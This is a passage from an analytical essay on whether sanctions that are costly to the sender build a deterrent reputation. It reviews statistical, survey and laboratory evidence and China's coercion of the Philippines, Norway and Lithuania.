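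The 60 per cent figure is the most relevant to onlookers because it measures the effect of a *general reputation*, which rests on a sender's conduct towards everyone. A *pairwise reputation* rests only on its conduct towards the state now deciding, so a costly sanction can deter third states only through a general reputation. Here the general effect is a little over half the size of the overall one. If, for illustration, the same 60 per cent increase applied to sanctions and each onlooker had a 5 per cent chance of committing a violation, backing down would raise that chance by three percentage points, to 8 per cent. In the earlier calculation, with one year of sanctions at $12 billion and ten opportunities ahead, sanctions would then break even if an average violation did $40 billion of harm.

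That number is unreliable because countries don't back down at random. A country that yields may have weaknesses that its neighbours can see and the control variables miss. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between pairs, backing down still predicted later challenges. But a government that had recently become weaker would be more likely both to yield and to face a challenge, whatever anyone thought of its resolve. Many of the factors that Press emphasises also had larger effects than past conduct did, and being neighbours had by far the largest.

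The evidence that standing firm helps is weaker. The estimated effect of winning by force is close to zero unless the analysis controls for how many disputes a country has recently been in. Earlier studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors found that states that had either conciliated or bullied an opponent in one crisis did worse against it later. A harsh sanction might therefore help the sender in later disputes by showing firmness, or hurt it by coming across as bullying.

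Another difficulty in applying these results to sanctions is that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo put countries that fought and lost in neither main category, because onlookers could take the outcome as either weakness or proof of resolve. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but gained politically, partly because it had been willing to fight a stronger enemy. A sanction that hurts the sender and fails to change the target's behaviour is more like Egypt's war than like a victory or a retreat. The study is therefore better evidence of the danger of backing down from a threat than of the benefit of such a sanction.

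Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo wrote on the website War on the Rocks that researchers had found reputation to matter in other areas, including alliances, government debt, separatist conflicts and economic sanctions. A critic they had challenged accepted, on the same site, that America's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. The two positions are compatible, because past conduct can change an observer's estimate without changing it enough to justify a war or an expensive sanction.

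### What people infer in survey experiments

Surveys can isolate the effect of past conduct, which historical records cannot do. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a description and measure how much each one changes people's judgments. When members of the American public judged how resolved countries were, they gave considerable weight to each country's capabilities, stakes in the dispute, current signals and past actions. Press is therefore right that people look at power and interests, but they also use information about the past when they have it.

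Respondents also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, which contradicts a well-known theory that elected leaders make more credible threats because voters punish those who back down. In a related experiment, a group of elite decision-makers judged both democracies and costly signals as the public did. If foreign officials think like this, a democratic sender starts with a worse reputation than an autocratic one and has more reason to avoid a public retreat.

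In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue on theoretical grounds that a leader's choices at home may affect their international reputation as much as past foreign policy does. If so, a sanction would be one piece of evidence among many, and an onlooker that had watched a leader govern at home for years might learn little more from it.

Governments' beliefs about each other's beliefs matter too. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* describes how a government that comes to see another as more resolved may become less resolved itself, which may in turn strengthen the other's resolve. A survey experiment in the study, on people it calls quasi-elites, found evidence of this kind of reasoning. Reputation could then have a larger effect than the change in any one government's opinion would suggest, as in Milgrom and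 Roberts' example of a threat that works although both possible violators know the sender is weak.

Survey respondents are told about a country's past conduct, whereas real observers have to notice a sanction themselves and decide that it is relevant.

### The chain-store game in the laboratory

Economists have also had people play the chain-store game for money. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had each monopolist play eight rounds against a series of different entrants. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, even when the experimenters had not created any strong monopolists for them to imitate. Kreps and Wilson's model requires onlookers to have some doubt about the sender, and the players seem to have had that doubt without the experimenters introducing it. But Jung and colleagues rejected several of the model's more specific predictions.

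Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had Princeton students play as defenders, who correspond to senders, or as entrants, who correspond to possible violators. They varied the number of opportunities to build a reputation by having each defender face either four or eight entrants in turn. One defender in three was of a committed type that always did better by fighting. Entrants knew these odds but not which type they were facing, and they could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 for letting the entrant in and 70 for fighting. On the scale of the earlier payoff table, *a* was therefore about 1.6. Defenders chose their response before learning whether the entrant had come in, so the researchers could see what they would have done even when nobody challenged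 them.

With eight entrants, the model predicts that uncommitted defenders are certain to fight the first three, who will therefore stay out. In fact, most first entrants came in and most uncommitted defenders let them. With four entrants, more than 80 per cent of first entrants came in, compared with a prediction of about 36 per cent. Defenders facing eight entrants were also 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than those facing four, although they had more to gain from fighting.

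Deterrence appeared later in the game. Entry fell after the first round, and from the third entrant on, entrants tended to stay out if the defender had never backed down and were significantly more likely to enter if they saw that it had. Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones. When a separate group of students played the game only once, uncommitted defenders fought 8 per cent of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games was probably meant to influence later entrants.

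Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several said afterwards that they took the 160 points every time because that seemed to earn the most. Others kept fighting until the next-to-last entrant, when there was little left to protect. Tingley and Walter report that Jung, Kagel and Levin also found that half of the inexperienced weak players who had not yet backed down still fought in the seventh of eight rounds. Practice helped somewhat, but after four runs of the game, uncommitted defenders with eight entrants ahead still gave way to the first about half the time.

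If governments resemble these students, a sender should expect onlookers to test it early even if its threat is sound, and may have to punish more than once before anyone is deterred. Onlookers that will deal with the sender for years may be even harder to deter. Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011), in *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, found that long-term partners challenge significantly more often than a series of strangers, although in equilibrium there should be no difference. One likely reason is that long-term partners can use what they learn from a challenge in later rounds.

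Tingley and Walter warn against assuming that heads of state behave like undergraduates. A more serious problem for the sanctions argument is that the experiment left out the question that divides Mercer and Press from their critics, which is whether past conduct carries over to a new situation. The entrants knew that a defender kept the same type and the same payoffs throughout a sequence, so they had no need to ask whether it had fought for reasons peculiar to the previous round. These experiments show that people use past conduct when they know that it carries over, but governments have to judge whether it does.

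### When a lesson carries over

A country's past behavior matters most in later disputes over a similar issue. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, countries that had backed down over territory faced many more territorial challenges, while backing down over anything else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect. They found much the same pattern for disputes over who should govern a country, but not for disputes over policy, perhaps because that category covers so many different quarrels. This complicates the reputational case for sanctions, which governments often impose over policies. A sender that punishes a breach of one rule should expect to deter breaches of that rule, but should not assume that it will deter breaches of other rules.

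Critics of the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021 argued that it would embolden Russia and China. For them to be right, observers would have to apply a lesson from a long war in Afghanistan to Ukraine or Taiwan, where the issue and the American stakes are different. The 60 per cent effect among uninvolved states is compatible with this. But the territorial results suggest that the effect would be weaker than the critics supposed, and according to Hopf, Soviet leaders did not reason this way about American conduct in Europe and East Asia.

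A new president may inherit the reputational damage from a predecessor's retreat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared countries whose leader had backed down and was still in power with countries where that leader had left office, and found no statistically significant difference between the effects. The survey experiment on quasi-elites found that both leaders and states can develop reputations. Others may also remember a costly sanction after the sender's next election, although the evidence for lasting credit is weaker than the evidence for lasting damage.

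Comparable stakes matter because a sanction shows only the minimum a government is willing to lose. If it accepts a loss of $12 billion to punish a violation, onlookers learn that it will pay at least that much over such an issue. A state that would cost $5 billion to sanction for the same offence should therefore take the threat seriously, but one that would cost $40 billion has learned much less. If a government instead backs down rather than lose $12 billion, it may still be willing to lose $5 billion, which is why smaller countries could learn so little from Clinton's decision on China.

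## Statistical evidence from past sanctions

If governments learn from how a sender has treated other states, the sender's record should help predict how its next target responds. Testing this requires a list of sanction threats that includes those the sender dropped and those that worked without sanctions. Most early statistical work relied on a collection by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, which had far fewer of these threats than a complete list would.

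The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which Clifton Morgan, Valentin Krustev and Navin Bapat assembled in 2006, cover disputes that began between 1971 and 2000. A case begins when an official announces that sanctions are possible, or when legislators draft a bill aimed at the target or pass a law that would impose sanctions under stated conditions. It ends when the target gives in, the two sides settle, the sender withdraws or the dispute stalls. The data include whether this happened before or after sanctions began. Morgan, Krustev and Bapat worked mainly from English-language news and reference sources, so they probably missed private threats and disputes between small countries.

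### A record of following through

Kleinberg used these data to test whether targets concede more readily to senders that have carried out earlier threats. She scored each sender by the share of its earlier resisted threats that ended in sanctions. A sender that met resistance four times and imposed sanctions twice scores 0.5. The score covers every target and issue, so it measures a general reputation. Senders with no history also start at 0.5, which, as Kleinberg admits, treats an unknown government like one that follows through half the time.

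Her main sample has 275 cases, with 30 senders and 72 targets. In 92 of them, the target gave in or agreed to a settlement before any sanctions began. In the other 183, the sender imposed sanctions 98 times and dropped the threat 85 times, so targets that held out avoided sanctions nearly half the time.

Kleinberg then estimated how the chance of success changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The table starts from a typical case. The changes in record, trade and military advantage are each one standard deviation, a common measure of how much cases differ.

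| Change from the typical case | Chance that the threat succeeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.29 |
| Sender's enforcement record rises from 0.68 to 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Sender's trade with the target rises from 1.7 to 6.4 per cent of its GDP | 0.22 |
| Sender's military advantage grows | 0.18 |
| Both the demand and the penalty are clear | 0.44 |

A better record raised the chance of success by about nine percentage points, and it made both outright concessions and negotiated settlements more likely. The estimate hardly changed when Kleinberg allowed for the United States behaving differently from other senders.

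The figure for trade matters most to a government considering a sanction that would hurt its own country. Targets seem to notice when a sender has a lot to lose, and they give in less often. By Kleinberg's estimates, a sender whose trade with the target is 6.4 per cent of GDP would need an enforcement record about 15 points better to have the same chance of success as one whose trade is 1.7 per cent. A good record can therefore make up for having a lot to lose, at least within the range of these cases.

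Clear threats were more successful still, and making a threat clear does not hurt the sender. But a government that intends to follow through is probably also more willing to spell out what it will do. Kleinberg cites John Odell's account of two American trade disputes in the mid-1980s. The United States told the European Community which industries it would hit and set tight deadlines. It kept its threat to Brazil vague because sanctions against Brazil faced more domestic opposition, and Brazil took a tough line. Brazil may have been responding to that opposition more than to the wording of the threat.

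Militarily stronger senders did worse, which is odd. Kleinberg suggests that when a much stronger state threatens only sanctions, the target may conclude that the sender does not care enough to do more. Sechser's argument that powerful states ask for too much and offer too little would also fit this result.

### How much one sanction adds

The nine-point gain overstates what a government would get from a single sanction, because it compares two whole records of past decisions. Kleinberg's score is the share of resisted threats that the government followed with sanctions, so each decision matters less as the record grows. The tenth time a target resists, imposing sanctions instead of backing down raises the score by 0.1, which on her estimates makes the next threat about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The hundredth time, the gain is about half a point.

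The United States accounts for more than half of the 275 cases. Even if all 92 successes had been American, targets would have resisted the United States at least 46 times, so by 2000 one more decision would have changed its chances by about one percentage point at most. If the probability of a violation also changed by one point, the earlier calculation for China would break even only if an average violation did $120 billion of harm.

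A simple average could considerably understate the effect of a single sanction on the sender's reputation, because foreign ministries probably give more weight to a recent, conspicuous decision than to one from twenty years earlier.

Kleinberg expected a target's own experience of a sender to matter more than what it had seen happen to others. She calculated a separate reputation score for each pair of countries, but it had no significant effect. Its coefficient was 0.10 (standard error 0.54), compared with 2.35 (standard error 0.80) for general reputation. In 87 of the 275 cases, the two countries had no other dispute in the sample, but leaving those cases out made no difference.

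This supports the reputational case, which depends on states learning from what happens to others. In military disputes, by contrast, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a weaker effect once they left out challenges by the states a country had yielded to. Governments may still learn from their own experience with sanctions. Most pairs had clashed over sanctions only a few times, so a pairwise score often rests on one or two events, and that noise can easily hide a real effect.

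### The puzzle of trade disputes

In 133 of the cases, nearly half of the sample, the sender demanded a change in the target's trade practices or economic policies. Threats did somewhat better in these cases, succeeding 56 times. A stronger general record of following through again helped, but a stronger record in trade disputes alone did not. When Kleinberg included both records in the same model, senders that had followed through more often on trade were less likely to win the next trade dispute than other senders with the same overall record, and the effect was statistically significant.

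She suggests that targets may see such a sender as protectionist. If a government seems to want the tariffs for their own sake, the target may gain nothing by giving in. The threat is then credible but lacks assurance, the promise that a target that complies will escape punishment. Beijing could have suspected that the protectionists in the coalition against China's trade status also wanted tariffs for their own sake.

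The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The negative effect is significant only when the model includes both scores, which overlap because the general record includes the trade disputes. The explanation also fits poorly with the military evidence, in which lessons from territorial disputes carried over mainly to other territorial disputes.

### Backing down and following through

Kleinberg's score combines sanctions and retreats in one number, so it cannot show which of them targets respond to. The political scientist Timothy Peterson separated the two in *Sending a Message*, a 2013 article on American sanction threats from 1971 to 2000. He asked whether a target was more or less likely to give in if another state had recently resisted and the United States had backed down, or had imposed sanctions on that state.

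According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, Peterson found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down, and weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions. Since he studied only one sender, lasting differences between senders cannot explain the pattern, as they might in Kleinberg's data, but differences between periods could. For example, a distracted or divided administration may back down from one threat and fail with the next for the same reason, even if the second target knows nothing about the first threat.

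Some asymmetry is to be expected, since onlookers learn little from a sanction they already thought likely. If an onlooker puts the chance of sanctions at 68 per cent, the average record in Kleinberg's sample, a retreat should lower its estimate of the sender's resolve about twice as far as sanctions would raise it (0.68 divided by 0.32 is about 2.1). If most states expect the sender to back down, a costly sanction should improve its reputation more than another retreat would damage it.

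Peterson's asymmetry implies that imposing sanctions does more for a sender's reputation if the sender has already threatened them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of targets give in when the sender has no recent record, 20 per cent after a retreat and 32 per cent after sanctions. A sender that has made a threat must either retreat or carry it out, so carrying it out raises the share of targets that give in by 12 percentage points. A sender that has made no threat can do nothing and keep its 30 per cent, so sanctions add only two points. If the same changes applied to violations in the earlier calculation for China, the break-even harm would be $10 billion per violation with a prior threat and $60 billion without one.

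On these numbers, most of the reputational reason to impose sanctions that hurt the sender comes from having threatened them. Whether the sender made a threat matters less when other states already expect it to act, for instance because it has promised to uphold a rule, since they may treat silence as a retreat too. The evidence that following through brings a benefit is weaker, but the benefit might still be substantial and vary too much from case to case for Peterson to estimate it well.

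### Onlookers outside the dispute

Kleinberg's research and Peterson's 2013 article both concern states that the sender had already threatened. The reputational case depends more on whether sanctions deter states that have not yet broken the rule. In *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) tested whether American sanctions changed the behaviour of such states and found no sign that they did.

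He defined the onlookers in two ways. In one set of tests, they were the other states in the target's region, and he checked whether they moved closer to the United States after it had imposed more sanctions there. He measured this by yearly changes in how often they voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly and in how tense or friendly relations looked in news reports. In the other set, which covered 1981 to 2000, the onlookers were habitual human rights abusers anywhere in the world. For these states, he also used an index of torture, political killing, political imprisonment and disappearances, which ran from 0 for the worst record to 8 for the best.

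Each additional American human rights sanction was associated with an average improvement of 0.005 points on that index the following year. The standard error was 0.016, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.04. None of his other tests led to a different conclusion, including those that grouped states by their alliances or by the international organisations they belonged to.

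The estimated effect appears to be close to zero and fairly precise, but his human rights tests have a serious weakness. Every onlooker in a given year could observe the same number of sanctions, so the tests are in effect comparing years, and there were at most twenty of them. Anything else that affected many countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War, could hide a real effect or make one appear where there is none.

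The regional tests have a different problem. A government that feared sanctions could quietly release its prisoners and still vote against Washington at the UN. The tests also count sanctions over any issue, so they treat sanctions on one country over a trade dispute as a signal to its neighbours about every issue. Venteicher suspects that his measures may be too blunt. He also points out that some onlookers might have moved closer to Washington while others rallied to the target, and the two responses would then cancel out in the average.

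Peterson (2014), in *Taking the cue*, asked a narrower question and found an effect. He studied whether abusive governments changed their treatment of prisoners and opponents between 1976 and 2000 when the United States imposed human rights sanctions on another country. Governments tended to improve, or at least to avoid getting worse, if they had reason to see themselves as similar to the target. He used Cox models, which estimate how likely an event is at each moment among the cases where it has not yet happened.

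Both findings can be right. Venteicher treated every habitual abuser as a relevant onlooker, whereas Peterson expected a response only from those that saw themselves as similar to the target. If one abuser in ten did so, and its score rose by 0.2 after each sanction, the average rise across all abusers would be 0.02, well inside Venteicher's margin of error.

However, researchers cannot directly observe how similar a government thinks it is to another, so they have to choose a proxy, and the result may depend on their choice. Similar states also tend to face similar pressures. If the United States was privately pressuring several abusive governments at once and sanctioned only the worst, the others might have improved because of the private pressure.

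*Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* (Peterson 2021) examines exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military purposes, since the Cold War. The onlookers in this study are possible suppliers of the target. Peterson matched lists of dual-use goods to the standard categories in trade statistics. He measured sanctions by American programmes against particular countries and by the yearly number of names on the Specially Designated Nationals list, the American list of sanctioned people and organisations. He focused on sanctions over matters such as nuclear proliferation, terrorism, armed aggression and human rights, where dual-use goods could help the target continue the sanctioned behaviour.

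He found that other countries exported fewer of these goods to states under American sanctions. He suggests that this is because their leaders enforce export controls more strictly and their firms see the business as riskier and more expensive. The finding is useful because shipments are easier to observe than intentions, and because the data are more recent than the TIES cases. But a drop in sales of centrifuge parts to a sanctioned country doesn't show that the supplier has been deterred from building a bomb. The supplier may also fear losing access to American banks, a fear that depends more on the power of the United States than on how much it is willing to suffer.

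| Study | Who counts as an onlooker | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venteicher, 2009 | States in the target's region, or habitual human rights abusers anywhere | Yearly change in UN voting, tension with the United States, or human rights | No significant effect |
| Peterson, 2014 | Abusive governments similar to the target | Improvement or worsening in human rights | Improvement, or no worsening |
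| Peterson, 2021 | States that might supply the target | Dual-use exports to the target | Lower exports |

Peterson's 2014 article comes closest to testing for the reputational benefit a sender would seek from sanctions that hurt it. If its finding holds, the sender should count future benefits only from states that see themselves as similar to the target, not from every state that hears about the sanction.

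### Which cases the data miss

Governments do not choose at random which threats to make and which to carry out. A sender that threatens only vulnerable states will build a strong record of following through and will also win more often, even if no target looks at that record. Kleinberg controls for trade and military power, but nobody can control for everything a government knows when it decides whom to threaten.

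Peksen and Peterson (2016), in *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, show one way this selection works. They found that from 1950 to 2005 the United States was less likely to impose sanctions when the target's allies had large economies that could replace the lost trade. In a London School of Economics article, *The US is more likely to impose sanctions on countries that have poor allies*, they add that policymakers hesitate when a sanction might make the United States look powerless to punish a country that defies it.

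Concern for reputation can be a reason not to impose a costly sanction. If the target finds other customers and carries on, onlookers may conclude that the sender is resolved but ineffective, and its threats will not frighten them much. The data on targets' responses cannot separate a reputation for resolve from one for effectiveness, because a sender that carries out its threats only when the sanction will hurt the target appears to be both resolved and effective.

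Deterrence causes another distortion. Suppose a hundred states are tempted to break a rule. If the sender has a weak reputation, 60 of them break it, and 20 of those give in when threatened. If the sender has a strong reputation, only the 30 most determined states break the rule, and six of those give in. The stronger reputation halves the number of violations, but the share of threats that succeed falls from 33 to 20 per cent. TIES would include only the violators, 60 in the first case and 30 in the second, and would omit the states that kept to the rule.

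Kleinberg's sample captures even less deterrence, because she leaves out cases in which TIES records sanctions but no earlier threat. In some of these, an unspoken threat that everybody understood may have failed. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of explicit threats, but it means that her study tests whether reputation helps a sender reverse a policy. Reputation may help more or less in preventing one. The bias from missing deterrence probably hides some of the benefit of a good reputation, while the bias from picking easy targets exaggerates it, and there is no way to tell from these data which is larger.

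The evidence supports following through on threats in general, but it does not show that sanctions build a sender's reputation in proportion to what they cost the sender. In Kleinberg's score, a sender gets as much credit for cutting off a country it barely trades with as for cutting off its largest supplier. Venteicher likewise counts sanctions without weighing what they cost the United States. Kleinberg recognises that onlookers might interpret a costly sanction differently from a cheap one, and leaves the question for later research. She also notes that her data cannot show whether any sender was trying to build a reputation.

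The cases also cover only a narrow part of world politics. Members of the G8, the group of large industrial economies plus Russia, made 83 per cent of the threats in Kleinberg's sample, and nearly half of all the threats concerned trade practices or economic policy. A government that gives in over a tariff can usually change it back later. Threats succeeded in only 14 of the 70 cases where the demand concerned the target's military position or territory, compared with 78 of the other 205. The sample ends in 2000, before much of the growth in financial sanctions, which let Washington hurt a country it does not trade with.

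Results from TIES can also depend on which cases and control variables a researcher chooses. PoliSciData summarises a study that ran many different models on the data and found that the involvement of international institutions and severe costs to the target were reliably associated with success at every stage. In Kleinberg's main models, threats backed by an institution did no better than others and perhaps worse, and the target's dependence on trade with the sender had no reliable effect. She left out 40 cases involving the European Union or its predecessors, which may explain part of the disagreement about institutions. Her estimate for reputation was steadier, between 2.3 and 2.4 in all four main models, but these were variations on one design and one set of cases.

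More cases of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would still leave out the states that never broke the rule. To measure deterrence, a researcher has to identify governments that were tempted to break the rule before they decided whether to do so, and compare what they did when the sender's record was strong with what they did when it was weak. This is hardest for diffuse offences such as human rights abuse, and easier for a specific activity that outsiders can watch for, such as the nuclear programmes Nicholas Miller has studied.

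## Making an example of a weak violator

A government can try to look tough by sanctioning a small country. It loses little trade, the target can do little in return, and other governments can see what it did. But as Jim Bunning complained in 1994, getting tough with small countries is easy, so a government without much resolve will do it too.

### What a cheap sanction reveals

Suppose onlookers think the sender has a 0.1 chance of being tough, and a tough sender always punishes. A weak sender would punish a small state nine times in ten, because this hardly hurts the sender, but a major trading partner only two times in ten. Of 100 such senders, 10 are tough and 90 are weak. If the violator is small, all the tough senders and 81 of the weak ones punish it, so onlookers who see the punishment should put the chance that the sender is tough at 10 in 91, or 0.11. If the violator is a major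 partner, only 18 of the weak senders punish it, and the chance is 10 in 28, or 0.36. A sender that lets either violation pass must be weak.

The table shows the probability onlookers should then assign to the sender punishing the next violation, assuming a weak sender's odds of punishing stay the same.

| What the sender has done | Belief that it is tough | Chance it punishes a major partner next | Chance it punishes a small state next |
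|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 28% | 91% |
| Punished a small state | 0.11 | 29% | 91% |
| Punished a major partner | 0.36 | 49% | 94% |
| Let a violation pass | 0 | 20% | 90% |

Punishing the small state hardly changes anyone's expectations. Other small states already thought punishment nearly certain, and a major partner raises its estimate by only one percentage point. But if the sender had let the small state off, the major partner would have lowered its estimate from 28 to 20 per cent. Punishment that costs the sender little therefore protects a reputation more than it builds one. This fits Peterson's evidence, which is stronger for the harm of backing down than for the benefit of following through.

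This protection can still be worth its cost. Compared with letting the violator off, punishing a small state makes the threat to a major partner about nine points more credible. Punishing a major partner adds about 29 points, but could easily cost a hundred times as much. So a government that faces a small violator has a good reason to act, but it shouldn't expect larger states to be more afraid of it afterwards. On these numbers, the sender would have to punish about fifteen small states in a row to gain as much as it would from punishing one major partner. That figure assumes that a weak sender decides each case independently. It is probably too low, because a government that can punish one small state cheaply can probably do the same to the next.

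If even a tough sender would punish a major partner only six times in ten, because it won't accept some losses, sparing one lowers onlookers' belief that the sender is tough from 0.1 to 0.05 instead of to zero. A sender that spares a small state cannot give cost as the reason, although onlookers might decide that it didn't care about the violation.

### China's choice of targets

China's use of this practice is the best documented. In *Cautious Bully*, the political scientist Ketian Zhang (2019) studied how Beijing responded to rival claims in the South China Sea between 1990 and 2015. Chinese analysts she interviewed explained its coercion with the saying "kill the chicken to scare the monkey". She argues that China coerces when it has a strong need to show resolve and the economic cost is low. If both are high, it coerces only over the issues it values most, such as Taiwan. Whether it uses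 its navy or milder tools, such as trade restrictions and coastguard ships, depends partly on its fear of driving the target towards the United States.

Zhang judged China's need to show resolve by how often other claimants challenged it and how widely the international news agencies covered the disputes. She finds that China used coercion in the 1990s and again from 2007, when the need was high and the economic cost was low. It used none from 2000 to 2006, when the challenges had subsided and it wanted a free-trade area with its south-east Asian neighbours.

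This pattern fits her theory, but the two factors changed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. The Dalai Lama's visits to Europe are more informative because one factor favored coercion and the other favored restraint. Zhang (2023) writes in *Tibet and the Dalai Lama Visits* that China had a strong need to show resolve from 1996 to 2002, and her theory predicted coercion because Tibet is one of China's core interests. China held back, which she attributes to its economic dependence on Europe and the United States. A large trading partner that knew this history would have had some reason to feel safe from coercion.

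Her main case is the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal. In April a Philippine naval ship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there. China sent patrol ships, cut off high-level visits and stopped 1,500 containers of Philippine bananas at its ports, citing pests. The ban lasted about a month and cost the Philippines an estimated $23 million. An official at China's commerce ministry pointed out that trade between the two countries made up 30 per cent of Philippine trade but only 0.89 per cent of China's.

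Former officials and analysts told Zhang that doing nothing would have given the Philippines and Vietnam a green light, and one said that Beijing was also thinking of Japan. The Philippines withdrew from the shoal. Zhang sets out to explain why China coerces, and she does not claim that coercion earns it a reputation. Vietnam, at least, does not seem to have been deterred. In 2014 it opposed Chinese oil rigs in disputed waters near the Paracel Islands, and Chinese ships rammed its vessels.

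Zhang also found that, even at its peak, China responded with coercion to fewer than 40 per cent of challenges. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the first time it failed to do so would have ended its reputation. If China's neighbours still take its threats seriously, they are probably judging its power and its interest in each dispute, as Daryl Press would expect, or looking at how it responds when a challenge becomes conspicuous.

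Beijing seems to look for targets that are both prominent and possible to punish without too much harm to itself, rather than simply the weakest offender. After 2006, it concentrated on the major European countries that received the Dalai Lama. Zhang thinks it did so because it most needed to show resolve there and could by then bear the consequences. The case studies in *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, include Mongolia and Lithuania but also Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada.

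### Sanctions on a strong state that cost nothing

A sender can also make a gesture against a powerful country that does the sender itself little harm. In *Performing Panda*, Onstad (2024) coded 52 events in which China used or threatened economic coercion against American targets during Xi Jinping's first two terms, from late 2012 to late 2022. She scored how openly the Chinese government acted and how likely the target was to resist. Early on, China relied on consumer boycotts of American companies, which it could deny having organised. After the trade war began in 2018, it passed sanctions laws and announced penalties against American officials and agencies.

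Onstad treats this change as a bid for reputation, but she considers most of the moves against the American government a performance. In January 2021 China announced sanctions on 28 officials of the Trump administration on their last day in office. It sanctioned Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, for visiting Taiwan in 2022, and left alone two congressional delegations that went soon afterwards. In 2019 a state newspaper threatened to cut off rare earths, minerals that American industry needs, and nothing followed. (China did restrict rare-earth exports in 2025, during a later tariff dispute.)

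Such gestures resemble the punishment of a small state in the Bayesian example. Almost any government would lose little by banning a retiring official from doing business with it, so onlookers learn little from the ban, however powerful the official's country is.

Coercion worked better on companies. The clothing chain Gap withdrew a shirt that it didn't sell in China, and Onstad thinks many other firms now censor themselves. She suspects a similar effect on governments, since many, including those of some Muslim-majority countries, declined in 2022 to support a UN debate on China's treatment of the Uyghurs. But a government might have voted that way because it wanted Chinese loans or disliked such debates on principle, rather than because it had learned from an earlier sanction.

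### Norway after the 2010 peace prize

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave its peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government stressed that the committee acts independently. China punished Norway anyway by suspending high-level meetings and talks on a free-trade agreement, subjecting Norwegian salmon to slower veterinary checks, and refusing importers licences for larger quantities. Open sanctions would have broken World Trade Organization rules.

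Norwegian exports to China still rose by more than 50 per cent between 2010 and 2014, as NewsInEnglish.no's *China trade rises despite boycott* reported. But they had been growing by almost 20 per cent a year before the prize, so the measures may still have slowed that growth. In *Too big to fault?*, the economist Ivar Kolstad (2016) estimated what exports would have been without the measures, using a "synthetic Norway", a weighted average of countries that together resembled Norway before the prize. He then compared its exports with the real ones. He gives a range for the damage because some of those countries may have picked up Norway's lost sales, which would make the damage look larger than it was.

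From 2011 to 2013, Norway lost between $125 million and $176 million in direct fish exports to China, and between $780 million and $1.3 billion in direct exports of all kinds. By 2014 its exports were back to normal. The loss was modest for Norway, at around 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of its total exports per year. This is based on the exchange rate of the time and total exports of about 800 billion kroner in 2010, a figure from Statistics Norway's *Export and import from China*.

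China seems to have lost even less. Norway supplied about a tenth of China's imported fish, and Kolstad found no significant fall in the tonnage China imported. Chinese consumers could buy salmon from other countries, or Norwegian salmon shipped through Hong Kong or Vietnam.

Kolstad found that Norway voted with China on UN human rights resolutions more often than its synthetic counterpart in the year after the prize, but he found no such difference in later years. Norwegian leaders declined to meet the Dalai Lama in 2014, but Kolstad cautions that they might have done the same without any sanctions. When the two countries restored ties six years after the dispute, Stone Fish and Ringen were among those who debated, in *Did Oslo Kowtow to Beijing?*, whether Norway had given in.

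All this concerns the target, but making an example depends on whether other governments changed course, and Kolstad can only speculate about that. He suggests that the prize and the Dalai Lama's visits may have given Beijing highly visible chances to signal its resolve, and that the threat of sanctions alone may now be enough to change what other states do.

If so, other governments may have been learning more about how much trade they would lose by offending China than about the strength of its resolve. Kolstad cites Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann, who found that receiving the Dalai Lama at a political level cut a country's exports to China by an average of 16.9 per cent in that year and the next. A foreign ministry that has watched several such episodes knows roughly what provokes Beijing and how much trade is at risk. The onlookers in the Bayesian example knew this from the start.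 Where real onlookers don't, a sanction that costs the sender little can deter small states even though it is weak evidence of the sender's toughness.

### Lithuania and the European response

In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". China downgraded diplomatic relations, Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs, and multinational companies came under pressure to drop Lithuanian suppliers. Lithuania sold very little to China directly, so it worried more about the pressure on multinationals than about losing those sales.

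Outside Lithuania, the clearest reaction was resistance to China, the opposite of what a sender would want. The European Union challenged China at the World Trade Organization in January 2022, and a law that came into force at the end of 2023 lets the EU retaliate as a bloc when another country uses trade to coerce a member. The EU had begun planning the law before the dispute, so Lithuania's treatment was not its only cause. But small states often belong to larger groups, so sanctioning one can cost the sender more than that state's trade alone would indicate.

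### What other states conclude

When a sender punishes small violators and spares large ones, it gives strong states evidence that they are exempt. They may have suspected this already, and each case in which the sender acts only because acting does it little harm strengthens the suspicion. Peterson's finding that abusive governments responded when they resembled the target also suggests that punishing a small state mostly influences other small states. Deterring small states does not solve the larger problem unless they could do most of the harm, and punishing a small violator of an AI agreement would have the same limitation.

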